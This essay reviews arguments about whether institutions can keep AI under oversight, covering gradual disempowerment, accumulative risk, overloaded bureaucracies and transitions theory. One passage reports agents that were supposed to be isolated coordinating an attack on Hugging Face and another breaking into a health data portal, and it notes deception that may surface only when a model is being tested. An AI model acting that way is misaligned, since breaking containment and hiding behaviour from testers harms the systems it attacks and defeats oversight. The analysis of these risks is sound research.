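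Kapoor and Narayanan answer that restrictions would gain governments only those few months, which they should use to build defences. Accepting this doesn't require believing that AI is a normal technology. *Nonproliferation is the wrong approach to AI misuse*, an essay on Helen Toner's newsletter, treats catastrophic misuse as a serious worry and still prefers resilience to a strict nonproliferation regime. RAND, a policy research organisation, argues that resilience becomes more important as AI risks grow more severe and spread more easily between systems. The case for resilience is therefore stronger than the forecast of slow diffusion on which Narayanan and Kapoor based it.

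Governments may not pursue resilience. Kapoor and Narayanan explain that it requires legislation, funding and cooperation among many agencies, while the executive branch can restrict a few companies on its own. They describe the American state as hampered by the veto points and procedures it has accumulated. In May 2026 they could point to no concrete federal action even on auditing and transparency, which both sides of the debate support.

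### Learning from harm when the first harm may be very large

Institutions can adapt without a disaster. Bernardi and colleagues distinguish reactive adaptation from proactive adaptation, which anticipates a risk. For example, two American research agencies, DARPA and ARPA-H, invested in protecting infrastructure before AI tools for finding software flaws had spread widely. Most successes in this literature, however, are reactive. Narayanan and Kapoor list garment factories, meatpacking, steamboats and mines as industries where firms competed by neglecting safety until regulation made them bear the cost.

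Regulators can learn faster from frequent small harms than from rare large ones, even when the expected deaths are the same. Suppose faulty medical software kills one person at a time, 100 times a year, while an engineered pandemic has a 1 per cent chance each year of killing 10,000 people. The expected toll of each is 100 deaths a year. Regulators would have 100 software cases to study within a year, but they would wait a century, on average, for their first pandemic, and 10,000 people would die in it. If the damage were irreversible, remedies would be useless, and people would have to build ways to avoid it and defend against it based on a forecast.

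Narayanan and Kapoor have two answers to this. The first is that many defences against rare disasters are worth having anyway. Controls on dangerous biological materials, for example, work against terrorists whether or not they use AI. The second is that people will trust a system with large tasks only after it has done well on small ones, so dangerous behaviour should show up early. This second answer fails if a system behaves well only while people are testing it. Narayanan and Kapoor acknowledge that leading models have shown some deception, but regard it as an engineering problem in which testers have the advantage because they can inspect the system's internals.

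Two incidents in 2026 give some reason to doubt this confidence. The Federation of American Scientists (FAS) reports that hundreds of supposedly isolated OpenAI agents coordinated an attack on Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, and that another OpenAI agent got into the data portal of Australia's public health system. OpenAI was still evaluating the agents that attacked Hugging Face, so the harm occurred before any organisation had adopted them. This counts against the guide's claim that risks arise when AI is deployed, not when it is developed. However, the attack was also a limited, visible failure of the kind institutions can learn from, and FAS reports that it prompted a worldwide debate about oversight. Debate is an early part of Bernardi and colleagues' cycle, and institutions will have adapted only if new controls follow and work.

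### What would count against the view

Narayanan and Kapoor say that an AI breakthrough tomorrow shouldn't make anyone more sceptical of their thesis. They consider the speed at which people adopt new AI applications a key thing to watch. The most damaging evidence against their thesis would be hospitals, banks or public offices handing consequential decisions to AI within a year or two, with no trial period and no effective check. Serious failures in systems that had passed every smaller test would undermine the claim that trust builds up safely. So would AI that automated its own research and then spread through the economy without the usual delays.

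The prediction about diffusion could also come true while the hope for institutions fails. If AI took twenty years to reach hospital scheduling, and auditors missed the same share of faults at the end as at the beginning, institutions would have had time to adapt but not used it. In their guide, Narayanan and Kapoor use air traffic control to show how slowly organisations take up new technology. It still depends on technology from the middle of the twentieth century, despite the evident drawbacks of failing to modernise it. But air traffic control is also an oversight institution, and it has had decades to adapt.

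## The case that dependence on AI will weaken institutions

Time to adapt helps only if somebody can make institutions use it. *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas et al., 2025) argues that AI could take that power away from ordinary people without a coup or a hostile machine. Governments and companies serve people partly because people vote and choose what to buy, and partly because they can't function without people's work. A state that needs taxpayers, clerks and soldiers has a reason to keep them healthy and reasonably content, whatever its leaders think of them. This dependence on people's work is easy to overlook because every society so far has had it.

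Workers can put less pressure on an institution if AI does their work. Suppose the nurses in the hospital example say the AI timetable is unsafe. The hospital listens partly because they could refuse to work to it. If it needed only a tenth as many nurses, it could ignore them more easily. Kulveit and colleagues call this kind of loss of influence across a whole society gradual disempowerment, and they think it could become effectively irreversible.

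### Losing leverage in the economy, culture and the state

Earlier machines took over particular tasks, and workers moved to others. Kulveit and colleagues expect AI to be different because it could compete for nearly all tasks, including new ones. People whose wages shrink buy less, so firms have less reason to make what those people want.

Culture has also depended on people, because beliefs and customs have needed human minds to spread. A belief that ruins its holders tends to die out with them. AI systems that write, recommend and hold conversations could spread ideas without that check.

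The state needs citizens to pay taxes and to staff its offices and security forces. Suppose a government gets £80 billion of its £100 billion annual revenue from taxes on wages. A month-long general strike would cost it about £6.7 billion. If taxes on AI companies replaced £60 billion of the wage taxes, the same strike would cost about £1.7 billion. Kulveit and colleagues also worry that law could become too complex for people to use without AI.

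The nearest precedent is the rentier state, which gets most of its revenue from oil or other natural resources. *AI Poses Risks to Democratic and Social Systems*, a March 2026 working draft by Guzman Piedrahita, Banerjee and colleagues in a group led at the University of Toronto, cites research finding that such states consistently have weaker democratic accountability. Norway is an exception. It stayed democratic after finding oil, though it already had strong institutions and kept taxing its citizens. Pensioners also complicate the argument, because they do little paid work and governments still court their votes. Kulveit and colleagues would have to show that votes lose their influence on governments once most voters, like pensioners, do little paid work.

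They answer that the losses reinforce each other. People normally use one system to correct another, for example by voting for a law that restrains companies. If automated firms grow rich enough to shape both the law and the news, voters lose that remedy, and the new laws may favour further automation. Guzman Piedrahita and colleagues likewise think AI is different because people could lose leverage everywhere at once. When economic elites captured governments in the past, the threat of unrest could still restore some balance.

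On this view, a threat model in which institutions stay fixed understates the risk by more each year, because growing dependence on AI would increase both the number of AI systems and the share of their faults that people miss. The argument still rests on incentives and analogy. It holds only if AI replaces most human work, but surveys of firms and workers up to late 2026 show AI mainly assisting with tasks.

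### Harms that add up, and capacity that doesn't come back

Institutions could also be worn down until they fail, even while they still need people. *Two Types of AI Existential Risk* (Kasirzadeh, 2024) contrasts a decisive catastrophe, such as a sudden takeover by a superintelligent AI, with an accumulative one. In the accumulative kind, a series of smaller disruptions weakens society's ability to recover, until another shock causes a collapse.

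Her illustration is set in 2040. Automation has eliminated nearly 40 per cent of the jobs that existed before 2025, fake media has made rational public debate almost impossible, and surveillance has destroyed trust in government. Then an AI-driven cyberattack cuts off power on three continents. Markets crash, people riot, and governments busy with their own emergencies can't coordinate a response. Regional conflicts grow into wars. A modeller who studied only the cyberattack, assuming today's institutions, would probably predict a recovery.

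Kasirzadeh considers the objection that civilisations have collapsed before without ending humanity. She replies that the modern world is far more interconnected, and cites Covid as evidence. Covid did show how fast a shock can travel, but the world recovered from it. She proposes a network of oversight bodies, each watching one sector and sharing data with the others, much as financial regulators look for risks to the whole banking system.

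In *Policy Myopia as a Mechanism of Gradual Disempowerment in Post-AGI Governance*, Sahoo (2026) offers a reason why weakened institutions might not recover. Policy myopia is the habit of focusing on visible crises and neglecting slower, less visible dangers. Sahoo imagines a time after AI has matched human ability in every area, when AI systems choose what officials see and favour whatever attracts attention. Each crisis then takes money and analysts from prevention. Officials who lack expertise hand more decisions to AI, and so lose even more expertise. The systems keep pursuing the values people initially gave them, and eventually nobody can change them.

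He puts the decline into an equation:

capacity next year = capacity this year × (1 − 0.08 × D − 0.09 if unused)

Capacity means an institution's ability to contest and change what the AI recommends. An institution that starts with a capacity of 100, delegates half its decisions and keeps using its capacity loses 4 per cent of it a year, which leaves 66 after ten years. One that delegates every decision and does not use its capacity loses 17 per cent a year and has about 16 left. In Sahoo's simulations, institutions reach a point of no return after about 18 years. Formal channels for contesting decisions and similar safeguards extend that to 25 years, and separately protected budgets for prevention extend it to 38.

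These dates deserve little weight. Sahoo takes the two rates of loss from research on outsourcing, organisational memory and individual skill, none of which measured a government working with AI of this kind. One work he cites for loss through disuse is a 2009 paper called *No temporal decay in verbal short-term memory*. The equation is a bigger problem because no term in it can raise capacity, even if an office hires ten good analysts after a scandal. The simulation assumes that capacity can only fall, so it can't show whether capacity will collapse.

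### Offices that stay open but stop working

Guzman Piedrahita and colleagues describe failures that need neither mass unemployment nor AI that matches people at everything. They treat government as a loop in which people send in demands, institutions process them, and the results come back in a form that people can understand and contest. Their seven threat models break the loop in different places:

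- **Belief homogenisation:** many people rely on a few similar models, which narrows the range of arguments in public debate.
- **Belief reinforcement:** personalised assistants harden what each user already thinks.
- **Congested bureaucracy:** AI-written submissions exceed what officials can read.
- **Epistemic flood:** plausible content becomes much cheaper to produce than to check.
- **Unauditable authority:** nobody can reconstruct how an AI-assisted decision came about.
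- **Normative centralisation:** governments that buy an AI system also import its developer's values.
- **Power concentration:** citizens lose leverage as AI replaces their work and participation, while the companies and states that control AI gain it.

The most direct threats to oversight are overloaded bureaucracies and authority that no one can audit. Complaints and appeals take effort to write, which has kept their number within what officials can handle. Officials could be overwhelmed even without AI. After the 2020 US election, activists flooded local offices with requests for public records, and Maricopa County in Arizona had to take staff away from running elections to find documents. AI lets one person produce thousands of distinct, plausible submissions for almost nothing, and agencies often have a legal duty to process them.

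Suppose a health ombudsman can read 1,000 complaints a year and receives 800. Then 20,000 AI-generated ones arrive. If the staff read 1,000 at random, they will see about 38 of the original 800. A filter that removes 95 per cent of the AI-generated complaints, and wrongly rejects 5 per cent of the others, still leaves 1,760 to read, and 40 patients' complaints are never read. Filtering is harder in practice, because a patient with a genuine grievance may have used AI to write it up. Agencies could respond with complicated forms or paid fast tracks, but people with money and lawyers would cope with those best.

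Officials can also redesign the way they hear from the public. In 2024 Taiwan, facing a wave of fake advertisements impersonating public figures, convened 447 randomly selected citizens in 44 online rooms. An AI system combined their proposals the same day. A law followed with support from several parties, and Guzman Piedrahita and colleagues report that impersonation ads fell by 94 per cent within a year. Random selection makes it hard to flood the process with invented participants, but it doesn't replace an individual's right to complain. *AI Should Facilitate Democratic Deliberation at Scale* (2026) favours such methods but accepts that their components have so far worked in carefully designed settings, not reliably across deployments.

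Unauditable authority arises when three obstacles combine. First, an AI system's account of its reasoning may not match the process that produced the decision, and investigators have no equivalent of cross-examination to find out. Second, a caseworker makes hundreds of decisions, but an AI system can make millions, too many for people to review one by one. Third, trade secrets and contracts may prevent auditors from examining the system at all. For example, a patient who appeals her place in a hospital's queue might get a fluent explanation that nobody can verify, from software the hospital has no right to inspect.

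People can be opaque too, and in some respects AI is easier to examine. An auditor can run the same referral through the system twice, changing only the clinic's code, which she couldn't do with a human clerk. Guzman Piedrahita and colleagues recommend such tests. *Administrative Law's Fourth Settlement* (2026) suggests that interpretability, the study of what happens inside AI models, might allow deeper scrutiny of AI reasoning than of human thought. A large volume of decisions is also less of an obstacle for an auditor who samples them than for a court that hears appeals one at a time.

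Better tools for reading a model's reasoning won't help an auditor who has no right to use them. *From Democracies to Autocracies* (Sania, Ziosi and Barez, 2026) traced six AI systems used under different political regimes, from the United States to China. Centralised systems under executive control, particularly in security and military bodies, often escaped formal oversight. Fragmented systems spread responsibility among so many parties that accountability was diffuse.

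### Where is the resistance?

In *Why do we need social singularity?*, Jedlička (2026), of the Czech Academy of Sciences, criticizes these accounts for treating technology as the thing that acts and society as the thing it acts on. He focuses on Kulveit and colleagues and on Kasirzadeh, though he credits them with bringing society into the study of AI risk.

Jedlička's first objection is that the disempowerment scenarios contain only feedback that makes matters worse, in which harm weakens institutions and weaker institutions allow more harm. He finds no loop in which harm alarms people and their response reduces it. Forecasts can also set off such a response. Just as a rumour that a bank will fail can cause the run that ruins it, a widespread belief that AI will disempower people could lead them to prevent it. Jedlička uses "social singularity" for the point at which reactions to an expected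 breakthrough become strong enough to redirect AI, possibly before any breakthrough happens.

Jedlička also objects that the public in these scenarios is passive. He argues that people who lose work or autonomy form unions, parties and protest movements, and that many of the workers now under threat are skilled professionals who may be good at organising. Others will mobilise to defend AI because their jobs depend on it. He therefore expects conflict, possibly violent, and doesn't claim that the critics of AI will win.

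Finally, Jedlička disputes the "global and permanent" disempowerment that Kulveit and colleagues envisage, because he expects countries to follow different paths. The European Union's labour protections and social security may soften the shock of lost jobs. China's Communist Party can restrain deployment, and can also control what people hear about it. The United States has relied more on voluntary measures. Early choices may become hard to reverse, a process known as path dependence.

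Jedlička's charge of passivity is slightly unfair to Kasirzadeh. Her graph of rising risk has dips for local recoveries, and the citizens she describes resist surveillance and riot when systems fail. But the resistance brings more surveillance, and the riots deepen the crisis. Kulveit and colleagues also consider unrest, but expect an AI-equipped security apparatus to contain it. Both papers include resistance, but it never succeeds. Sahoo's equation, which Jedlička doesn't discuss, fits his criticism better than either paper.

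Jedlička's history shows that people resist new technology, but it offers weaker evidence that resistance works. The Luddites, English textile workers, broke machines in 1811 and 1812, and farm labourers attacked threshing machines in the Swing Riots of the 1830s. Both groups lost, and mechanisation continued. Jedlička himself describes their direct impact as often short-lived. The printing press helped spread the Reformation and perhaps contributed to the Thirty Years' War, but that upheaval is hardly evidence of oversight. Politics did direct a technology in his railway example, where an Act of Parliament in 1846 settled a dispute between companies over the width of British track. However, no popular movement forced that decision.

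Marxism and the Hollywood writers' strike of 2023 support his argument better. Marx's predictions gave workers' movements a programme, and those movements changed the societies he had described. The screenwriters demanded rules on the use of AI and got some in their new contract. Yet in both cases people had power because employers needed their labour, and a studio that could do without writers would have had little reason to settle.

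Kulveit and colleagues' argument gives a reason to doubt that organised labour's past successes can be repeated. Protest works when a government needs the protesters to work and pay tax, and needs soldiers who might refuse to fire on them. If AI supplies the revenue, the work and the force, protesters have far less to bargain with. The earlier successes would then be poor evidence about the future, because they all date from a time when the state depended on people.

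The reply, though, describes a late stage, after AI has replaced most workers and much of the security apparatus. If AI spreads as slowly as Narayanan and Kapoor expect, people would have decades of leverage before then. So whether Jedlička is right depends largely on whether people recognise the danger and organise while employers and governments still need them. If each step seems harmless until their leverage has gone, Kulveit and colleagues are right. Jedlička accepts that events could follow the gradual scenarios for a long time, that a failed revolt might strengthen the existing order, and that past success in correcting course doesn't guarantee success with AI. His critique is a good reason to reject decline as the default forecast, but it doesn't show that decline is unlikely.

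### Telling decay from ordinary change

An office that replaces clerks with software hasn't necessarily decayed. Sahoo proposes several warning signs of decay, including a growing gap between the speed of AI recommendations and of human decisions, shorter careers in prevention work, and fewer challenges to AI recommendations. Each has an innocent explanation. Faster computers widen the speed gap even if officials deliberate as carefully as ever, and people may challenge fewer recommendations because the recommendations have improved.

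An independent check can show whether appeals have fallen because decisions improved or because people contest fewer of the wrong ones. Suppose a benefits office makes 10,000 decisions a year, 1,000 of them wrong, and receives 500 appeals. After it adopts AI, appeals drop to 100. If outside reviewers recheck a random sample and find that the error rate has fallen from 10 per cent to 2 per cent, the office has improved. If the rate is still 10 per cent, people are contesting fewer of its mistakes. The check works only while somebody outside the office can still recognise a wrong decision.

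Ordinary decline and the decay Sahoo describes would also look different after a scandal. In an ordinary decline, such as one caused by budget cuts, a serious failure brings inquiries, new staff and a lower error rate. With the decay Sahoo describes, failures would recur and the capacity wouldn't return, even if voters and ministers wanted it back.

To test the broader claim about leverage, Kulveit and colleagues suggest measuring AI's share of the economy separately from the shares that go to labour and capital. Governments' reliance on wage taxes would also be worth measuring. If that reliance fell steeply in several countries but their governments remained just as responsive to voters, the comparison with oil states would be much weaker. If responsiveness also fell, and by as much in countries with strong unions and courts as in those without, Jedlička's expectation that national institutions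 will lead countries to different outcomes would look doubtful.

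## The transitions view: technology and institutions change together

Jedlička's objection to one-way accounts of technology and society is familiar in transitions research, the study of how societies move from one technology to another. Researchers in this field call such changes co-evolution, in which technology and institutions each change the conditions under which the other develops. For example, a law creates a market, the market supports an industry, and the industry lobbies to keep or change the law. If oversight of AI develops like this, auditors' work will affect how many hospitals buy AI.

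The field's main framework is the multi-level perspective, which Arie Rip and René Kemp sketched in the 1990s and Frank Geels expanded in 2002. Wesche and Hendriks (2026), in *The Multi-level Perspective on Sustainability Transitions*, call it the dominant approach to studying the shift towards cleaner energy, transport and food. Most of its evidence comes from those subjects, so applying it to AI requires some adaptation.

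### Niche, regime and landscape

The framework has three levels. A niche is a protected setting in which a new technology or practice can develop before it competes in the main market. A grant that pays one hospital to run an AI-generated timetable alongside its manual one creates a niche, because the software can make mistakes without its developer losing its only customer. A socio-technical regime is the set of established rules, habits and beliefs that keep a technical system running as it does. The landscape is the set of wider conditions that nobody in the system can control, such as wars, recessions and slow cultural change.

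Researchers distinguish the regime from the system. The system is the tangible part, such as the hospital's software, operating theatres and staff. The regime is the rules people follow when they use it. Geels and Schot (2007), in *Typology of sociotechnical transition pathways*, sort these rules into regulative, normative and cognitive ones. A legal limit on waiting times is regulative. A doctor's duty to speak up for an urgent patient is normative, and the manager's belief that a timetable is sound if it looks like last week's is cognitive.

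The system can change without the regime changing, and vice versa. The hospital could replace its booking clerks with AI while the manager still approves timetables under the old rules. Or a court could hold software makers liable for late treatment, which might change how everyone behaves without changing any equipment. A threat model that covered only the equipment would miss the court's decision.

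Germany's move to renewable electricity, the main case in Wesche and Hendriks, shows the levels interacting. Wind and solar power began in niches supported by public research money. The Chernobyl accident of 1986, a landscape shock, turned public opinion against nuclear power and prompted some farmers and campaigners to put up wind turbines. A 1990 law then required utilities to buy renewable electricity at 90 per cent of the retail price. It passed partly because the government was preoccupied with reunification. In 1994 the environment minister, Angela Merkel, thought it unlikely that renewables would ever supply more than 4 per cent of the country's electricity.

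By 1997 the law had defenders. When the utilities persuaded the government to propose lower prices, wind and solar associations, metalworkers, farmers and church groups protested, and parliament rejected the plan. Later the technology's success changed the law. Solar panels spread much faster than anyone had expected, and the surcharge that paid for renewables rose from 1.3 to 6.24 eurocents per kilowatt-hour between 2009 and 2014. The government cut the guaranteed prices several times and in 2017 introduced competitive bidding, which suited large companies. Renewables supplied 44.6 per cent of German electricity in 2022. An analyst trying to forecast that in 1990 would have had to foresee both falling costs and who would come to benefit from the law and fight for it.

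A rule requiring AI audits could create its own supporters in the same way. Firms would form to do the audits and would defend the rule, but they might also oppose a stricter method that made their training worthless.

### When the inspectors arrive

Transitions researchers usually divide a transition into four phases. *Conceptualising Socio-Technical System Reconfiguration* (Geels and Turnheim, 2022) describes what happens to policy in each.

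| Phase | The technology | Rules and oversight |
|---|---|---|
| Experimentation | Costly and unreliable; survives on grants or patient investors | No settled standards; public support is small |
| Stabilisation | Gains a foothold in small markets; one design becomes dominant | Design guidelines and best practice; professional groups form |
| Diffusion | Competes with the old system in the main market | Political fights over regulations, taxes and subsidies |
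| Institutionalisation | Replaces the old system | New agencies inspect it; professional standards and training courses |

In this sequence a technology gets its own inspectors last, because an inspectorate needs a stable design to inspect, a standard to inspect it against and enough users to justify the budget. By the time all three exist, the hospital's booking clerks have gone. In *AI Governance Should Be Examined Through the Lens of Infrastructure*, the Oxford political scientist Jörg Friedrichs (2026) finds a similar order in the history of steam, electricity and the internet, where regulation followed adoption and infrastructure, and he expects the same of AI.

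This order is only a tendency, and parts of oversight can come early. Governments act from the first phase, if only by funding research, and the EU passed its AI Act while most firms using AI still used it only to help with tasks. A forecaster therefore needs to ask which part of oversight will be late. A general statute may come years before dependence on AI, while inspectors with the skill and access to examine a hospital's scheduling system arrive well after it.

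### Four pathways and what they would mean for overseers

Many transitions do not end with a newcomer replacing the old system. Geels and Schot distinguish four pathways a transition can follow, depending on how strong the landscape pressure is, whether a niche innovation is ready when the pressure comes, and whether that innovation competes with the regime or can be added to it. They were not writing about AI, but the pathways have quite different consequences for auditors and regulators.

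In the transformation pathway, moderate pressure arrives before any alternative is ready, and established organisations adjust their own rules. Dutch cities' adoption of sewers is an example. In the 1850s doctors found that infectious disease was more common around overflowing cesspools and other filth. City governments, which answered to the about 15 per cent of the population who could vote, wanted to keep taxes low and did little. Over the following decades industrial slums made the problem worse, Pasteur's work explained how disease spread, and wider voting rights gave politicians a reason to care about poor districts. The Hague built sewers in 1893, and Amsterdam followed in 1914.

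If AI took this route, hospital inspectors and courts would keep their roles and slowly learn to handle it, under pressure from doctors and patients' groups. The Dutch case suggests that this can work, but slowly. It also lends some support to Kulveit and colleagues, because reform sped up as more of the people living with the filth gained political influence.

Technological substitution occurs when a regime comes under strong pressure and a rival technology is ready. Steamships first survived in harbours, on inland waterways and on mail routes that the British government subsidised from 1838. They displaced sailing ships between 1870 and 1890, helped by the opening of the Suez Canal, and the established shipbuilders could not shift to iron and steam. Inspectors' skills can become obsolete too, because someone who knows how to question booking clerks may not know how to test software. *The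 enactment of socio-technical transition pathways* (Geels, Kern and colleagues, 2016) adds that a new technology may fit the existing rules, or its supporters may get them rewritten to suit it. Current law on waiting times, for example, might simply cover an AI supplier as well.

Reconfiguration starts when people add an innovation to the existing system to solve a small problem. Further changes follow, until the system has a different structure. American factories took up machine tools, conveyors and electric motors piecemeal before engineers combined them in mass production. Geels and Schot consider this pathway especially relevant to systems made up of many technologies, such as hospitals. It also most closely matches how most firms use AI now, as an aid within older workflows. The danger for oversight is that no single step looks big enough to prompt a review. A hospital might use AI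 to send reminders, then to fill cancelled slots, and then to rank referrals, without changing the rules written for reminders.

De-alignment and re-alignment begins with large, sudden pressure that makes people lose faith in the regime before a replacement exists. Several innovations then compete, sometimes for decades, until one wins. Geels and Schot's example is the American change from horses to cars, although they concede that the fit is imperfect because electric trams dominated for a while. Overseers on this pathway would spend years without settled standards. The old inspectors would have lost their authority, and each rival AI system might come with its own way of being checked.

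Formal rules can also change without being repealed, and Geels and colleagues borrow four terms for this from political science. Layering adds a new rule on top of old ones, such as an AI checklist in an ordinary hospital inspection. Conversion gives an existing policy new goals, and displacement slowly replaces old institutions with new ones. Drift changes what a rule does through how people carry it out, as when the manager's approval of the timetable becomes a formality. Drift is the most likely to mislead a threat modeller, because the human check is still in the rulebook and the threat model will still include it.

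### Why people get stuck with an arrangement

Lock-in is the state in which an arrangement has become costly to leave, even if a better one exists. Wesche and Hendriks group its causes into three families:

- Techno-economic lock-in comes from money already spent, and from the lower costs and better performance that scale and long practice bring. A hospital that has paid to connect all its records to one scheduling system would have to pay again to leave.
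- Social and cognitive lock-in comes from routines, relationships and ways of thinking. An auditor who has dealt with the same supplier for ten years may stop looking for certain faults.
- Political lock-in comes from regulations that favour established firms, and from those firms' lobbying to keep them.

All three can hold an oversight method in place as firmly as they hold a technology. An audit firm has trained its staff in one method, its clients know how to prepare for it, and a law may refer to it by name. This is not always harmful, because the statutes and habits that delay better audits can also delay the kind of decline that Sahoo models. For example, a legal right of appeal may outlast a minister who opposes it.

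In *Competing Technologies, Increasing Returns, and Lock-In by Historical Events* (1989), the economist W. Brian Arthur showed how lock-in can arise by chance. Users in his model choose one at a time between two technologies. Each user has a preference, but a technology also becomes more attractive as more people adopt it.

Two invented audit methods can stand in for the technologies. Method A reviews a hospital's records, and method B tests the AI system while it runs. Half of all hospitals prefer A and half prefer B. To a hospital that prefers B, B is worth 60 points and A is worth 50 before anyone has adopted either, and each earlier adopter of a method adds 0.5 points to it. That hospital will choose A if:

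50 + 0.5 × (A's adopters) > 60 + 0.5 × (B's adopters)

Rearranging gives:

A's lead in adopters > 10 ÷ 0.5 = 20

Once A leads by more than 20 hospitals, even hospitals that prefer B choose A. Every later hospital then adds to A's lead, so B never catches up. If the other half prefer A just as strongly, B wins in the same way once it leads by more than 20.

In this calculation, the winner depends on the order in which hospitals choose, regardless of which method finds more faults. If the two kinds of hospital arrive at random, each method has an even chance, and lock-in takes 441 adoptions on average. If a pilot scheme gives A the first ten adopters, A's chance of winning rises to about 74 per cent.

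Geels and Turnheim list five reasons Arthur gave for such gains from adoption. In the case of audits, firms spread their training costs over more clients, auditors learn from use, software makers build compatible tools, hospitals can compare results with one another, and information about the method becomes easier to find. One method displaces the other only if these gains can outweigh hospitals' preferences. If the gains stopped after a method's first 15 adopters, they could add at most 7.5 points, less than a 10-point preference, and both methods would survive. The model also assumes that hospitals never switch after choosing and that no regulator intervenes.

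A regulator could pay hospitals that prefer B to stick with it, but the payment needed rises with A's lead, from a little over 5 points per hospital when A leads by 30 to over 40 when A leads by 100.

This growing difficulty is one half of the Collingridge dilemma. In *The Social Control of Technology* (1980), David Collingridge pointed out that people can easily change a technology while it is new, but they don't yet know what harm it will do. By the time they know, so much depends on it that change is slow and expensive. When the regulator needs only 5 points to settle the matter, it has too little experience to tell which audit method is better, and once it can tell, it needs 40. Bengio and colleagues' evidence dilemma also concerns acting too early or too late, but Collingridge explains why waiting makes correction harder.

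Collingridge's remedy was to prefer decisions that people can reverse or correct easily, because some will turn out to be wrong. *Before the Stack Hardens*, a working paper on AI infrastructure, applies similar reasoning to government decisions about computing, cloud services and data centres. Governments are making these decisions before anyone can know the long-run effects, so the paper focuses on whether they can still observe, audit, revise and leave the arrangements afterwards. For the hospital, that could mean a contract that guarantees access to the system's logs and keeps bookings in a format another supplier can read.

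### Treating AI as infrastructure

Herrera applies transitions theory to AI as a whole, which he calls an emerging regime. He describes a loop in which finance pays for infrastructure such as chips and data centres, infrastructure makes AI more capable, and more capable AI may raise productivity. The expected productivity attracts more finance. Expectations can exceed results, and Herrera warns that firms may then automate more to justify what they have spent. For example, a hospital group that had borrowed heavily to buy its scheduling system would have a reason to dismiss the booking clerks before finding out whether it could manage without them.

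Herrera sees governance as acting on every part of this loop rather than as a stage at the end of it. Financial supervision affects how much firms borrow to build data centres, competition policy affects who controls them, and purchasing rules affect which systems hospitals buy. This view need not contradict the four phases, which mainly describe when specialised agencies have tended to appear. Herrera is concerned with where institutions can intervene, and he argues that they will find a technology's course hard to change if they wait until it is embedded.

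He names four capacities that effective governance needs: observing changes, interpreting how a change in one part of the system affects the others, having the means to alter the course of change, and revising those means as conditions change. A health regulator could lack any of them. It might not know that sixty hospitals run the same scheduling software, or not realise that one bad update would delay patients in all sixty. It might have no power to order a repair, or be unable to revise a standard written for a version that no longer exists. Assessing each capacity separately is more informative for a threat modeller than a single score for the strength of oversight, because a regulator that lacks one capacity may get little use out of the rest.

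Herrera cites Naser's *Governing AI as Infrastructure* (2026) for the claim that the instruments of AI governance must increasingly treat AI as infrastructure and not only as a tool. An overseer would check whether a tool is accurate, fair and safe, but with infrastructure she must also examine dependence, access and replacement, the subjects of Herrera's three tests. A scheduling system might pass every accuracy test and still be a serious hazard if all the hospitals in a region relied on it and had no substitute.

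In *Public Utility for What?*, the legal scholar Julie Cohen argues that the very large datasets behind generative AI are themselves becoming infrastructure, but that current initiatives focus on models and their uses instead. *The urban right to AI* (2026) argues that if AI is infrastructure, the public has to take part in governing it, because that includes deciding which risks are acceptable and who has legitimate authority.

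Herrera's framework is conceptual, and he says he hasn't tested its propositions. He uses Spain and Chile only as illustrations. Spain benefits from EU regulation and public supercomputers but depends on foreign suppliers for advanced chips, large-scale cloud services and many leading models. A regulator with good rules may therefore still have little power over the company that supplies an AI system. It is also debatable whether AI is a regime yet, because most firms still use it only superficially.

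### What critics objected to, and what defenders changed

Herrera's "regime" includes chips and data centres as well as rules, whereas Wesche and Hendriks use the word only for rules and institutions. Critics have long complained that the term is hard to define. Geels and Schot quote Berkhout and colleagues (2004), who objected that researchers could define a regime at several levels. A switch from coal to gas is a change of regime to someone studying fuels, but only a change of input to someone studying the whole electricity system. Similarly, AI scheduling might transform a hospital's booking office but be only a minor improvement for the hospital as a whole.

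Geels and Schot replied that researchers must decide what they are studying before they apply the three levels. Later scholars separated the tangible system from the rules, and used categories from institutional theory to identify the rules. This made it clearer what to look for but did not provide a unit for measuring how strong a regime is, so two researchers could still disagree about whether one was weakening.

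Other critics said that the theory understated how much people's actions matter and described change as rising from niches. Its defenders responded by revising it substantially. Geels and Schot developed their pathways partly to answer the objection about niches, and Wesche and Hendriks report that researchers increasingly regard simple replacement by a newcomer as the exception. Geels and colleagues then rewrote the pathways around who builds the technology and who wins disputes over rules.

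They compared Germany, where newcomers such as households and farmers built small-scale renewables, with Britain, where established companies built large-scale ones. By 2014 renewables supplied 26.2 per cent of electricity in Germany and 19.1 per cent in Britain. Policy changes later altered the course of the transition in both countries. A comparison of two countries can't show how much of the difference was due to institutions, but it fits Jedlička's expectation that countries will take different paths with AI.

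The choice of cases is a bigger problem for forecasting. Researchers pick transitions that they already know took place, and Geels and Schot acknowledge that their examples are successful ones. Somebody who studied ten technologies that ended up with a safety agency would learn nothing about how often none appears. The typology is also so flexible that a researcher can fit almost any history into it afterwards. The Dutch sewers have some features of substitution, the American car mixes two pathways, and a transition may switch pathways partway through. Defenders point to hundreds of case studies and have begun to study how old systems decline, but adding more cases chosen with hindsight doesn't remove the bias.

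Krueger, Halder and colleagues (2026), in *From Critical Transitions to Sustainability Transformations*, compare theories of large-scale change from physics, ecology and the social sciences. They find that the multi-level perspective relies mostly on metaphor and case studies and does not anticipate when a new regime will take over. Epidemiologists have a threshold, because an infection spreads if each case causes more than one other in a population without immunity. Nobody has an equivalent number for when hospitals can no longer do without AI.

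Geels and Schot list four signs that an innovation is ready to spread: a settled design, powerful backers, improving price and performance, and more than 5 per cent of the market. An analyst could look for the same signs in a new audit method. But an innovation that is ready may wait decades for an opening, as steamships did, and the opening often comes from a landscape shock, which is outside the theory's scope. Geels and Schot aim to explain how events and people's reactions to them combine, and they say that the pathways are not deterministic.

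### Putting the feedback into a threat model

The transitions view gives no dates, so it can't supply probabilities, but a threat modeller can still use the feedbacks it describes. In the earlier invented example, the number of faults doubled every year whatever happened to oversight. A version with feedback could assume that the first year in which more than 100 faults get through causes a scandal. Hospitals then stop buying AI systems for a year, and the government pays for better audits that halve the share of faults missed. After that, growth resumes.

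| | Year 1 | Year 2 | Year 3 | Year 4 | Year 5 | Total that get through |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No feedback: faults | 100 | 200 | 400 | 800 | 1,600 | |
| Get through (50% missed) | 50 | 100 | 200 | 400 | 800 | 1,550 |
| With feedback: faults | 100 | 200 | 400 | 400 | 800 | |
| Share missed | 50% | 50% | 50% | 25% | 25% | |
| Get through | 50 | 100 | 200 | 100 | 200 | 650 |

The feedback prevents more than half of the harm, yet by the fifth year as many faults get through as in the year of the scandal. Better audits restore confidence, so hospitals buy more systems, and this growth offsets the improvement. A model that treated oversight and adoption as separate trends would not show this effect.

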